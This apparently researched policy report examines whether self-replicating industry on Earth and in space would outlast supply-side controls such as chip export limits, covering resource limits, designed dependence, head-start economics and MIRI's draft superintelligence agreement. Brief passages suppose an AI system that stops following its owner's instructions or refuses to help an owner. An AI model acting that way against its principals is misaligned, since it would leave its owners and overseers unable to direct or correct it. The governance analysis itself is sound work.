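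Governments on Earth could use force against industry in space. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft, which weighed about half a tonne, hit a small asteroid at 6 kilometres a second after a ten-month flight. A similar impact would wreck a factory. But DART had one target that couldn't dodge, and NASA had no rival to worry about. Destroying thousands of small plants would take thousands of interceptors, and attacking another state's installation could start a war on Earth.

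The industry might have a few sites that matter more than the rest. Metzger and colleagues suggest that one laboratory on the Moon could hold all the lithography machines and ship chips to every other site. This would be efficient, but it would create an upstream chokepoint that inspectors could watch or an enemy could destroy, so an owner who expected either would build several laboratories.

The most effective way to police a self-replicating industry might be with another one. Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control such an industry in space would have a permanent lead over any nation that started later. If both industries doubled every year, a rival that began five years late would always be 1/32 the leader's size, and the leader would have enough capacity to watch it closely. The lead would last only if the leader kept growing at least as fast as the rival. A rival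 that doubled every ten months instead of every year would catch up 25 years after it started.

### What has actually flown

No one has sent anything into space that comes close to Metzger's first shipment. The missions of 2025 and 2026 landed on the Moon or reached asteroids, and mostly took measurements.

Firefly, a Texas company, landed its Blue Ghost lander on the Moon in March 2025. Dinner (2026), in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*, calls this the first completely successful commercial landing. The lander worked through 346 hours of daylight and lost power after sunset, according to Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed* (2026). A lunar factory would have to survive every night for years. A few days after Blue Ghost landed, a second American lander, Athena, fell on its side before its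 drill could reach the soil, and a Japanese company's lander crashed that June. Kelso (2026), a former space shuttle flight director who later managed commercial lander development, points out in *Landing is only the beginning* that one successful landing doesn't show that a system can handle repeated deliveries to the same place.

On 5 December 2026, Tianwen-2 took its first sample from its target asteroid, using brushes and jets of gas. The probe matched the asteroid's rotation by itself before touching down (Li 2026, *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling*). Such sampling is useful practice for mining, but the quantities are tiny. The largest asteroid sample so far, which a NASA mission brought back in 2023, weighs about 122 grams.

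Private asteroid mining has a weaker record. AstroForge launched a small refinery demonstration in April 2023 but failed to run it in orbit (Snowden, *An update on Missions 1 and 2*). Its second mission was Odin.

Two lunar landers have passed tests on the ground. Thompson (2026), in *Blue Origin's Lunar Lander Just Passed Its Toughest Test Yet*, reported in May that Blue Origin's cargo lander had passed a test in a vacuum chamber. NASA (2026) reported in October that the Griffin-1 lander had passed its tests, and Gohd (2026), in *Private Griffin moon lander gets put to the test*, reported that its launch was planned for later in 2026. The American companies Interlune and Vermeer showed a full-size prototype of a lunar excavator in May 2025. They plan to run the first tests of a tool for preparing landing sites in 2028, according to *Автономные роботы построят базы на Луне*, a Russian-language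 news report.

The rest are plans:

- NASA awarded three companies a total of $600 million in June 2026 for four landings in support of a Moon base (Kovac (2026), in *NASA unveils four new missions*, has the details). In the same month it was still asking industry how to speed up the technology for working on the surface, as Hall (2026), in *Accelerate Lunar Surface Technologies*, explains.
- AstroForge intends to send its next probe to meet a near-Earth asteroid in 2027.
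- The United Arab Emirates plans to launch a tour of seven asteroids in March 2028, ending with an attempted landing, according to Kuthunur (2026), in *UAE unveils lander for bold 7-asteroid mission set to launch in 2028*.
- Firefly's lander for the lunar south pole is due to launch in 2029.

SpaceX has the most ambitious plan. In August 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company would use robots to build factories on the Moon. *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026) describes factories that would make AI satellites, including their solar panels and radiators, and an electromagnetic launcher that would throw the satellites into space. Musk gave few details of the robots and didn't mention making chips on the Moon. Panels and radiators are heavy and fairly simple, so it makes sense to build them there first.

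Nobody has yet reported making a useful product from lunar soil or asteroid rock. The nearest precedent is on Mars, where a NASA instrument made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere between 2021 and 2023.

### When would Earth lose its hold?

The supplier of the first seed can attach conditions to it, and a chip supplier can keep imposing conditions for as long as the industry needs its chips. A stockpile would weaken the chip supplier's control at first, as it would on Earth. At 99.9 per cent closure, about 3 tonnes of parts would cover the first five doublings, but the first ten would require about 100 tonnes, as much as the seed itself.

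Earth would lose most of its control if the industry reached full closure, ran without human operators and spread to many sites. If it doubled every year, it could grow from barely visible to enormous in about 15 years, and a mission to the main belt might take six of those years. Governments could still punish an owner on Earth, who would have staff, property and money here. This would be difficult if the owner were a great power, and it wouldn't work on an AI system that had stopped following its owner's instructions. Customs officers also couldn't stop everything the industry sent to Earth, because if it ran AI systems on its own chips, it could transmit the results by radio.

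For most supply-side controls, though, escape into space would come too late to matter much. A country able to make advanced chips on the Moon without foreign suppliers could almost certainly make them at home first, so it would already have escaped the control. Space matters more if governments restrict self-replicating industry itself, by inspecting factories on Earth and limiting their growth. Owners who wanted to avoid these restrictions would have a good reason to move production into space.

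## Which controls could survive self-replicating industry?

A fully closed industry would escape controls on anything it could manufacture. Controls might still survive on resources that no factory can create, on machines that their makers have deliberately kept dependent, and on the first seed. Of these, the seed looks like the most promising basis for a lasting control and natural resources the least promising.

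### What replication can't create

A self-replicating industry can multiply its mines and power stations, but not the ore, land and sunlight they depend on. These limits slow growth for everyone, but they give one government power over another only if it controls much of a resource for which the other has no tolerable substitute.

Copper is probably the most important metal constraint, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would mean mining about 800 million tonnes, as much as people have ever mined. Miners took the richest ore first, so the average grade has fallen from about 2 per cent copper in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. In an economy ten times today's size, the poorest ore in use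 would contain about 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming grains of their own, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Binder estimated how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would need as the economy grew, using today's methods.

| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times | Where production is concentrated | Possible substitute or other source |
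|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× | Many countries | Not needed |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× | Many countries | Aluminium |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× | Indonesia (about 60%) | Nodules on the deep-sea floor |
| Dysprosium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | Southern China and Myanmar | Weaker magnets |
| Iridium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | Mainly South Africa | Equipment that needs no iridium |

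These increases would slow growth only slightly, because mining is a small part of the economy. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed ten times as much equipment, the growth rate in Binder's model would fall from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Manufacturers could also switch from copper to aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

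Dysprosium and iridium are better candidates for a chokepoint, because so few places produce them. The world produces 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year. Electrolysers are machines that split water to make hydrogen. One type needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt, so a year's world output would equip at most 20 gigawatts, but another type needs no iridium.

Dysprosium is scarce partly because it occurs with much larger amounts of other rare earths. An industry might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of unwanted metals to get one tonne of dysprosium. This would ruin most mining companies, but an automated economy could stockpile or discard the surplus. Japan still hasn't replaced Chinese dysprosium, largely because nobody wanted to pay for the alternative, and cheap robot labour would lower that cost. A country cut off from dysprosium could probably keep producing, but with higher costs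 and heavier motors.

*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) contrasts nuclear weapons, whose raw materials were not widely available, with future manufacturing based on carbon, which is everywhere. This slightly overstates the difference, because uranium ore is fairly common and only enriched uranium is scarce. An industry that could build its own centrifuges would remove most of that scarcity, and inspectors would then have to rely on finding the plants.

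### Energy, land and heat

Binder expects only oil to run truly short. The world has burned about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover roughly another 1.5 trillion. Building a second copy of everything the world economy owns would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels with today's methods. Expanding to five times today's size would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than remains. Natural gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

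The alternative is to run industry on electricity from solar or nuclear power. The table gives Binder's growth rates for factories running around the clock, before accounting for construction delays. The solar and nuclear figures use projected costs for 2030.

| Energy source | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times as much equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
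| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

The solar figure is probably too high, since four hours of storage won't last through a night.

Suppose a country with plenty of oil refused to sell any to a rival, and the rival switched to solar power, since nobody can embargo sunlight. The rival's industry would grow 2.2-fold while the first country's quadrupled, giving the first country a lead of about 1.8 to one. If the rest of the world grew at a similar pace, cheap oil would be running out by then and the first country would have to switch to solar too, so the embargo would be a real but temporary handicap.

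Control of land could restrain private owners long after controls on parts had stopped working. A solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, so supplying all the energy the world now uses would take about 2 million square kilometres, an area the size of Mexico. If energy use then doubled seven times, the solar farms would need more than all the dry land on Earth. No government owns enough land to deny it to other states, but governments together control nearly all of it, so a company or private group could use the land it needed only if some state allowed this or at least paid no attention.

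Heat would eventually limit growth on Earth, because almost all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts the world's energy use at 20 terawatts and calculates that, at recent growth rates, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 400 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in 13 years.

Heat would become a problem much sooner. Fewer than seven doublings would increase energy use a hundredfold. If that energy came from nuclear or fossil sources, it would heat the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, eventually warming it by around 3°C. Solar panels would add less heat, since much of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway.

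The planet's ability to radiate heat into space isn't a chokepoint, because nobody can withhold it. But whoever grew first could produce most of the waste heat the climate can tolerate, and latecomers would then have to accept a smaller share, add to the climate damage or move industry off the planet.

### Machines that can't work alone

A supplier might sell machines that need its continuing help to copy themselves. The best-known proposals for such machines come from research on molecular nanotechnology, which would build products by positioning individual molecules. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carried a full description of itself, but the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed leaving that description out of the machine.

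Freitas and Merkle call this the broadcast architecture. It works as follows:

1. A central computer stores the plans and breaks them down into simple steps.
2. It broadcasts each step to a large number of small machines, called constructors.
3. The constructors carry out the step without storing the plan.
4. If the steps describe another constructor, each one builds a copy, which also does nothing until it receives instructions.

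The constructors in Merkle's early design received both their instructions and their fuel from outside. An instruction can be as basic as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. In living cells, the nucleus similarly sends copies of genetic instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which assemble proteins but do not store the instructions. NASA's 1980 team considered this kind of arrangement for its lunar factory, with workers on Earth directing the machines.

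The arrangement makes each constructor smaller and simpler, and lets the operator switch to a new product at any time. Freitas and Merkle also call it "inherently safe", because an escaped constructor would be inert.

Customers could also escape a supplier's control by recording the broadcast instructions for building a constructor and playing them back. Jacobstein suggests encrypting the broadcast. Encryption might not be enough if a machine would accept the same encrypted message twice, so each machine would also need to reject old messages. To do that, it would need some memory and a processor, which would make it harder to copy and give the customer something to tamper with.

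The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes nanotechnology, included broadcasting in safety guidelines that grew out of a 1999 workshop. Another suggestion was to make replicators depend on a fuel or ingredient that doesn't exist in nature. This "vitamin architecture" turns the vitamin parts of a nearly closed factory into a deliberate safeguard, as Ellery proposed to do with salt on the Moon. The version of the guidelines in Freitas and Merkle adds several other measures:

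- machines that stop working after a set date
- encrypted blueprints, so that any copying error scrambles the whole design
- control signals routed through the entire machine, so that no part works separately
- a record of every act of replication

The guidelines also distinguish products from the means of developing them. Anyone could have products that didn't threaten global security, but only people who accepted the guidelines should get the development tools. A supplier could apply the same principle to ordinary industry by selling as many cars, houses and solar panels as people wanted while keeping the robot factories.

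### When an owner could remove the dependence

These measures mainly protect against accidents and careless use. An owner who wants to be independent can work for years on replacing the missing fuel, which a machine that breaks loose by accident would not do. With general-purpose factories, the owner could build a computer to issue new instructions, or redesign the machines to run on something common. Jacobstein concedes that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get round most built-in controls. Freitas and Merkle accept that a safe design doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous one, and they recommend banning the most dangerous kinds and watching for violations.

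But redesign is possible only if the owner's factories can make whatever is missing. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two imaginary desktop factories to show how a supplier might prevent this. The full factory takes in acetylene gas, turns it into tiny standard blocks and assembles the blocks into products. The assembly-only factory buys the blocks. Both can make the same range of products and would seem much alike to a customer.

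The assembly-only factory is simple enough to be built from blocks, so it can copy itself. The full factory would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery to copy itself. A full factory can make an assembly-only one, but neither kind can make a full one. A customer could therefore start with one assembly-only factory, end up with a million, and still have to buy every block from someone with a full factory.

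Even an owner with general-purpose factories might not be able to replace a controlled input before stocks ran out. Suppose an industry depends on an artificial catalyst and has a year's stock, but finding a substitute takes three years. A cut-off would stop the industry for two years. The supplier could lengthen the stoppage by selling only small amounts at a time, which would keep the owner's stock low.

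An owner also needs somebody to do the redesigning. In an automated industry, this would probably be an AI system, which the supplier might control. Even an AI running on the owner's own computers might refuse to help, and that control wouldn't depend on scarcity.

These conditions are most likely to hold for a small country or a company that bought its whole industry from one source. A great power would have engineers, ordinary factories and probably its own AI. It might also have a choice of suppliers. A supplier that sold unrestricted machines could take customers from the others, much as competing nuclear exporters once offered weaker restrictions to win sales. Designed dependence could therefore help a strong supplier control weaker customers, but it wouldn't do much to restrain an equal.

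### Seeds, designs and the AI that runs them

A government that could no longer gain anything by withholding chips might instead withhold the means of building self-replicating industry, including the seed, the designs for its machines and the AI that runs them.

At first, a seed would be about as easy to control as AI chips, since it would be a large physical object that few countries could make. That might not last, because anyone who bought an unrestricted seed could become another supplier. Designs and AI software are even harder to control because thieves can copy them.

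Governments have already tried to control AI models directly. Binder notes that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, a few days after its release because of its hacking abilities. But to build an industry, someone who stole the software would also need computers to run it and enough equipment to make the first machines. An industrial country already has plenty of equipment, so the AI and the designs would matter most to it. A small group that stole both might still be unable to use them.

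Seeds might also be spread around the world from the beginning. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson imagines that American companies develop the most capable AI. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries, so the companies would earn a great deal by hiring out their AI abroad. The AI might direct workers in existing German factories to build the first self-replicating robots. Those robots and the ones they built would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the United States would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies, and might lose the business to Chinese competitors.

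Davidson expects that keeping the technology secret would also be very hard. Competitors can learn from a model's answers, from the mere announcement that a method works, or from taking a robot apart. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems did all the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. This is plausible for unpublished research, but competitors could still buy a robot and dismantle it.

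### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries begin with identical seeds of size *S*, one of them *L* years before the other, and each industry doubles every *T* years. When the first has been growing for *t* years, its size is *S* × 2^(*t*/*T*), and the second's is *S* × 2^((*t* − *L*)/*T*). Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

2^(*L*/*T*)

If capacity doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the follower's capacity. The table shows the ratio for the same head start at other doubling times.

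| Head start | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years | Every 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 years | 32 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 32 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

Economies have typically doubled about every 30 years, so a two-year lead has hardly mattered. It could matter a great deal in a fast-growing automated economy. If industry doubled every year, a control that delayed a rival by two years could leave it with a quarter of the leader's industry, even after the rival caught up technically.

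The ratio stays constant only if both industries grow equally fast. If the leader doubles every *T*₁ years and the follower every *T*₂, then *t* years after the follower starts, the ratio is

2^(*L*/*T*₁) × 2^(*t*/*T*₁ − *t*/*T*₂)

A leader with a fourfold advantage might decide to consume half of what it could reinvest, and so double every two years instead of every year. If the follower reinvested everything and doubled every year, it would catch up in four years. Followers can also grow faster by copying what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century.

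The gap could widen instead. Davidson considers an economy whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size, because more output pays for more robots and research. Starting from output *Y*₀, its output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. Take a leader with twice the follower's output that initially grows at 0.6 a year. After one year it would be 3.5 times as large as the follower, and after 18 months it would be 11 times as large. The formula gives the leader infinite output two months later, so it can describe only a limited period. It also leaves out trade and copying, which Davidson treats as the main objections.

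Any advantage from starting first would shrink if limits on land or heat stopped the leader's growth, since the follower could keep growing until it reached its own limits. The leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest while it was ahead might stay ahead permanently. Davidson is unsure whether a country with, say, 60 per cent of the world's output could take much more than 60 per cent of what is available in space, and other countries would have good reason to object if it tried.

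### Could a leader keep others out?

Davidson concludes that a leading country, or group of allies, would first need more than half of world output. If it had only a quarter and everyone else traded freely with one another, the others would form an economy three times its size and could outgrow it. The United States and its allies already have more than half. The United States alone has about a quarter, but Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise could take America's to about 70 per cent. This is one historical example, and Britain had no competitor with nearly the same technology.

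The leader would also have to stop trading with its rivals, or trade only on terms that preserved its lead. Davidson recognises that no country makes everything it needs and supposes, for illustration, that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half the total. But the losses might not be equal. If the leader depended on Dutch lithography machines and its rivals needed nothing comparable from it, the leader could lose far more than they did. It would be safer to start making the missing parts before cutting off trade.

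Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Most likely, the United States and its allies would do this by extending today's controls on AI chips. Supply-side controls would then help create the lead, which would in turn help enforce them. Early leaks might therefore end both the lead and the controls.

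A single company would find this much harder. Davidson generously supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of equipment while it has a monopoly on the best AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's equipment would have to double nine times to overtake it. To do this in nine months, it would have to double every month. At one doubling a year, it would take nearly nine years even if the rest of the world added no equipment, and governments would have ample time to step in.

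The country with the best AI may also not have the fastest-growing industry. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building automated industry, even if they lost the race to develop the AI. If one country controlled the best AI and another had most of the factories, each would have something to withhold from the other.

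They also discuss the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from economies having taken about 30 years to double. But a country that is twice as large because it has twice as many factories of the same kind wouldn't have weapons 30 years more advanced. Nuclear weapons also make size less decisive. A rival with a quarter of the leader's industry might still be able to destroy the leader's cities, so the leader couldn't simply order it to give up its seed.

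### Watching for new seeds

A leader that wanted to keep others from obtaining seeds would have to find any that leaked. Its ability to look for them would grow with its industry, since factories that make robots can also make satellites, drones and sensors. Jacobstein expects better sensors to make treaties easier to verify, at least where inspectors have more advanced technology than those they inspect.

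The area of land to be watched stays the same as industry grows. Suppose a leader starts with 150,000 surveillance drones and doubles the number every year. After ten years, it would have about one for every square kilometre of land on Earth. Checking what happens inside buildings might not get easier, because the number of legitimate factories could double every year too. If each one needed an inspection, the work would grow as fast as the number of inspectors.

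A small secret industry would be easy to overlook. A 100-tonne seed that used as much power per tonne as NASA's lunar design would need about 2 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. After five doublings it would need 64 megawatts, and after ten about 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. An owner might be able to hide a few thousand tonnes of machinery, but would almost certainly fail to build an industry the size of a great power's in secret.

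The purpose of the control therefore matters. Jacobstein warns that a 99.99 per cent effective ban still leaves the 0.01 per cent who ignore it. A leader that only wants to remain the strongest can tolerate a few small industries, because one that starts ten years late and grows at the same rate will always be about a thousand times smaller. But if it wants to prevent anyone from making a nuclear weapon or a new pathogen, being a thousand times larger doesn't help unless it finds the workshop in time.

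Monitoring would survive the end of scarcity better than most supply-side controls, but it can only detect a factory, and someone with enough power would still have to close it.

### Scarce for whom?

The conclusion that supply-side controls are "temporary" could mean that inputs stop being scarce for the owner of a self-replicating industry, for anyone who obtains a seed, or for everyone.

The arguments support the first meaning fairly well. Limits on oil and ores would make some owners' growth slower or more expensive, but would rarely let another country stop it. Designed dependence wouldn't bind a state that had built its own machines. The main uncertainty is whether any single country can reach full closure, including chips.

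Whether a seed would free its holder from supply-side controls depends on what it contained. A stolen set of general-purpose machines probably would, if it came with the designs and an AI willing to run the machines. Even a million copies of a factory that could only assemble the supplier's blocks would not. A customer who bought them and built a whole economy around those blocks might depend on the supplier more than before.

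The third meaning doesn't follow from self-replication, because it depends on what the owners of seeds choose to share or fail to guard. Davidson's German example suggests that commercial pressure could spread seeds quickly, but a determined leader might prevent this for a while. During that time, countries without a seed could face a stronger supply-side control than any that exists now, because a government that withheld the seed would also deny them the means to replace anything else it refused to sell.

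## How long could a policy of restraint rely on supply controls?

A control that eventually fails may still be good enough if, by then, the policy it supports has ended or has other support. Proposals for restraint range from a draft agreement on AI that might have to hold for decades to some versions of the long reflection that would take a million years or more.

### The long reflection

MacAskill described the long reflection in two 2018 interviews. In the first, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. In the second, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he put the length at perhaps a million years.

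MacAskill thinks these periods are short compared with the future they would affect. If humanity survives for a billion years, spending 10,000 of them on reflection is like spending seven hours of an 80-year life deciding what to do with the rest. Ord suggests centuries or more, and longer still for decisions such as whether to settle other galaxies. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue meanwhile. Ord's model is the Renaissance, which also took several centuries. Both philosophers are judging how much time would be worth spending, and neither predicts that people will spend it.

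Neither of them proposes to enforce the long reflection through supply controls. MacAskill's version begins only once humanity has cut the risk of extinction almost to zero and has much more powerful technology than today's. By then, AI might be running the economy, with people keeping the final say on moral questions, and self-replicating industry could well exist.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal, a society well placed to reach a very good future. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), his provisional list of what such a society might need includes material abundance, advanced technology, and institutions that nobody can easily overturn. A world that stayed safe by keeping its industry small would fit this goal poorly.

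Critics such as Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson object that humanity could hardly make itself safe without making large, irreversible decisions about global government and space colonies. According to *Long reflection*, people were supposed to reflect before making these decisions. Setting up a permanent system to deny inputs to everyone would be another decision of this kind.

### Bostrom's case for lasting prevention

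The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a different reason for wanting restraint to last. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually draw a black ball, and it will very probably devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance are much stronger by then.

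In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. Governments couldn't restrict the ingredients, because they are everywhere. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world.

Bostrom thinks restricting materials works very well against some threats, but not against those whose ingredients are already common. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones can provide more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if protection remains much harder than destruction.

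For dangers like these, Bostrom argues that the world would need policing that could stop almost every attempt in advance, and global governance strong enough to bind states. One illustration is a device that everybody would wear and that would send video and sound to monitoring centres. At $140 per person, it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom doesn't recommend building such a system and accepts that it could help a tyranny stay in power.

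Supply controls can prevent someone from building a weapon only while some essential input stays scarce. The owner of self-replicating industry could make many of the inputs that are scarce now. Prevention would still have to continue indefinitely, because knowledge of how to build the weapon doesn't expire.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team has written a much more concrete proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to build it safely.

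The agreement would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |

The limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so companies had already passed the upper limit when the draft came out.

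To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips and move every large cluster into monitored buildings. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives governments 120 days to do this. A cluster would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they were, because 16 H100s would need two years at full speed to carry out 10²⁴ operations.

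The controls would also cover new chips. According to MIRI's *Summary*, plants that make AI chips would have to accept monitoring or close, and nobody could sell advanced AI chips or the machines that make them without approval. These restrictions would rely on the same concentrated supply chain as today's export controls.

The coalition would also ban or supervise research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. Scher and colleagues think the coalition could practically enforce this, because probably at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its facilities.

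The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect it to last "potentially decades", and think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They suggest lifting the restrictions once several conditions hold:

- Researchers have a record, over several years, of successfully making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
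- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously.

Members would review the agreement every three years and could leave with 12 months' notice. The remaining members could use that year to make sure the departing country had no means of building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might fail before its work is done, because of countries that never joined or secret projects in member countries. Leaders who suspected a secret project might feel they had to abandon the agreement and race against that project.

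The longer a policy has to last, the more reliable its controls have to be. The table shows the highest yearly risk of failure that would still leave a 90 per cent chance that the controls last the whole period. The first two periods are illustrative, because the proposals mention only "decades" and "centuries".

| Proposal | Assumed length (years) | Highest acceptable risk of failure per year |
|---|---|---|
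| MIRI's agreement | 30 | 1 in 285 |
| Ord's long reflection | 300 | 1 in 2,850 |
| MacAskill's, first interview | 10,000 | 1 in 95,000 |
| MacAskill's, second interview | 1 million | 1 in 9.5 million |

Even in their most successful period, from 1991 to 2014, nuclear controls let one new state acquire weapons in 24 years.

### Why control of computing power may not last

Chip controls can stop a dangerous AI system only if training it takes a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's methods, 10²⁴ would be enough in a little over six years. In ten and a half years, 10²² would be enough, and nobody would be checking training runs below that level. 16 H100s could do that much computation in about a week.

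This is why the agreement restricts research as well as chips. Without those restrictions, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary improvement.

Lennart Heim, who wrote the paper on computing power with Sastry, has argued that this kind of governance may work only for a limited time. Better algorithms would eventually let small groups train systems that once required a supercomputer, so controlling chips would delay this by years or perhaps decades. Large companies and governments would have the same algorithms and far more chips, and Heim hopes they could use their better systems to defend against everyone else's. But a self-replicating industry that made its own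 chips could remove that advantage too, since its owner might end up with more chips than the defenders.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about US controls on China, citing smuggling and DeepSeek, which built highly competitive models with limited hardware. It recommends several layers of control: limits on training, restrictions on what people can ask models to do, and checks on who rents computing power. Getting round all three would be much harder than getting round one. This layered approach is sensible for customers who depend on someone else's models or data centres, but a country with its own chips, data centres and models could ignore every layer.

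### Could chip controls prevent the industry that would undo them?

The claim that self-replicating industry will defeat chip controls is somewhat circular. Such an industry needs very capable AI in place of workers, and that AI needs advanced chips. If chip controls prevent anyone from building that AI, the industry may never develop, and the controls could last indefinitely.

This objection works only if the controls apply to everyone. US export controls don't, because they leave American companies free to develop the best AI they can. They might delay a self-replicating industry in China while one grew in the United States, and the American industry's owners could then sell or lose the technology.

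An international agreement would have the same weakness if any capable state were exempt, formally or in practice. That state might have refused to join, or it might be the United States or China, which lead the coalition. Its council acts by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself.

Even if every state complied, self-replicating industry might arrive by other routes:

- **Specialised robotics.** MIRI notes that the research limits would explicitly permit industrial automation. Many systems that each did one job well might gradually take over mines and factories. People would still have to design the equipment, but people also designed today's chipmaking machines.
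- **Existing models.** The agreement would let people keep using the AI they already had. Binder points out that language models can already run robot arms and fly drones, though not well enough to replace most workers.
- **Older or fewer chips.** The draft counts chips as advanced if their manufacturing process is 28 nm or finer, so many of the chips in motors and sensors would fall outside that definition. A robot could also carry an AI chip of its own, far below the limit of 16, as long as the robots didn't pool their computing power.

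All of these would probably be slower than using AI that could do any human job, and they might not lead to full closure. The objection therefore has some merit. Chip controls that began early and covered everyone could prolong their own effectiveness, perhaps by decades, although it's hard to see how they could do so forever.

The objection is much weaker if restraint begins after advanced AI exists. A ban on new chips would leave the old ones running, and people could copy the software onto any suitable computer they had. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. They think the same applies to AI that can do much of the work of AI research, and that the necessary controls would be more invasive.

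They wrote this in November 2025. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026, so that point may now be close. The long reflection would presumably start later still. By then, the AI needed to run automated industry would be available, and it would be too late for chip controls to prevent its development.

### Could governments restrain the industry itself?

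If chip controls can't reliably prevent self-replicating industry, governments could try to limit the industry directly. They would need a new agreement, because MIRI's proposed agreement would allow industrial automation.

Binder doubts that such restraint would be stable. If one American state banned the robots, its neighbours would get the investment. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base and could make far more weapons. Even a country with few people could become a military power, since it would no longer need workers to make arms or many soldiers to use them. The temptation to build the robots would never fade, and Binder expects that someone would give in to it.

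The more countries there are, the more likely it is that at least one will abandon restraint. Suppose there are 190, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them maintain restraint for ten years is about 15 per cent.

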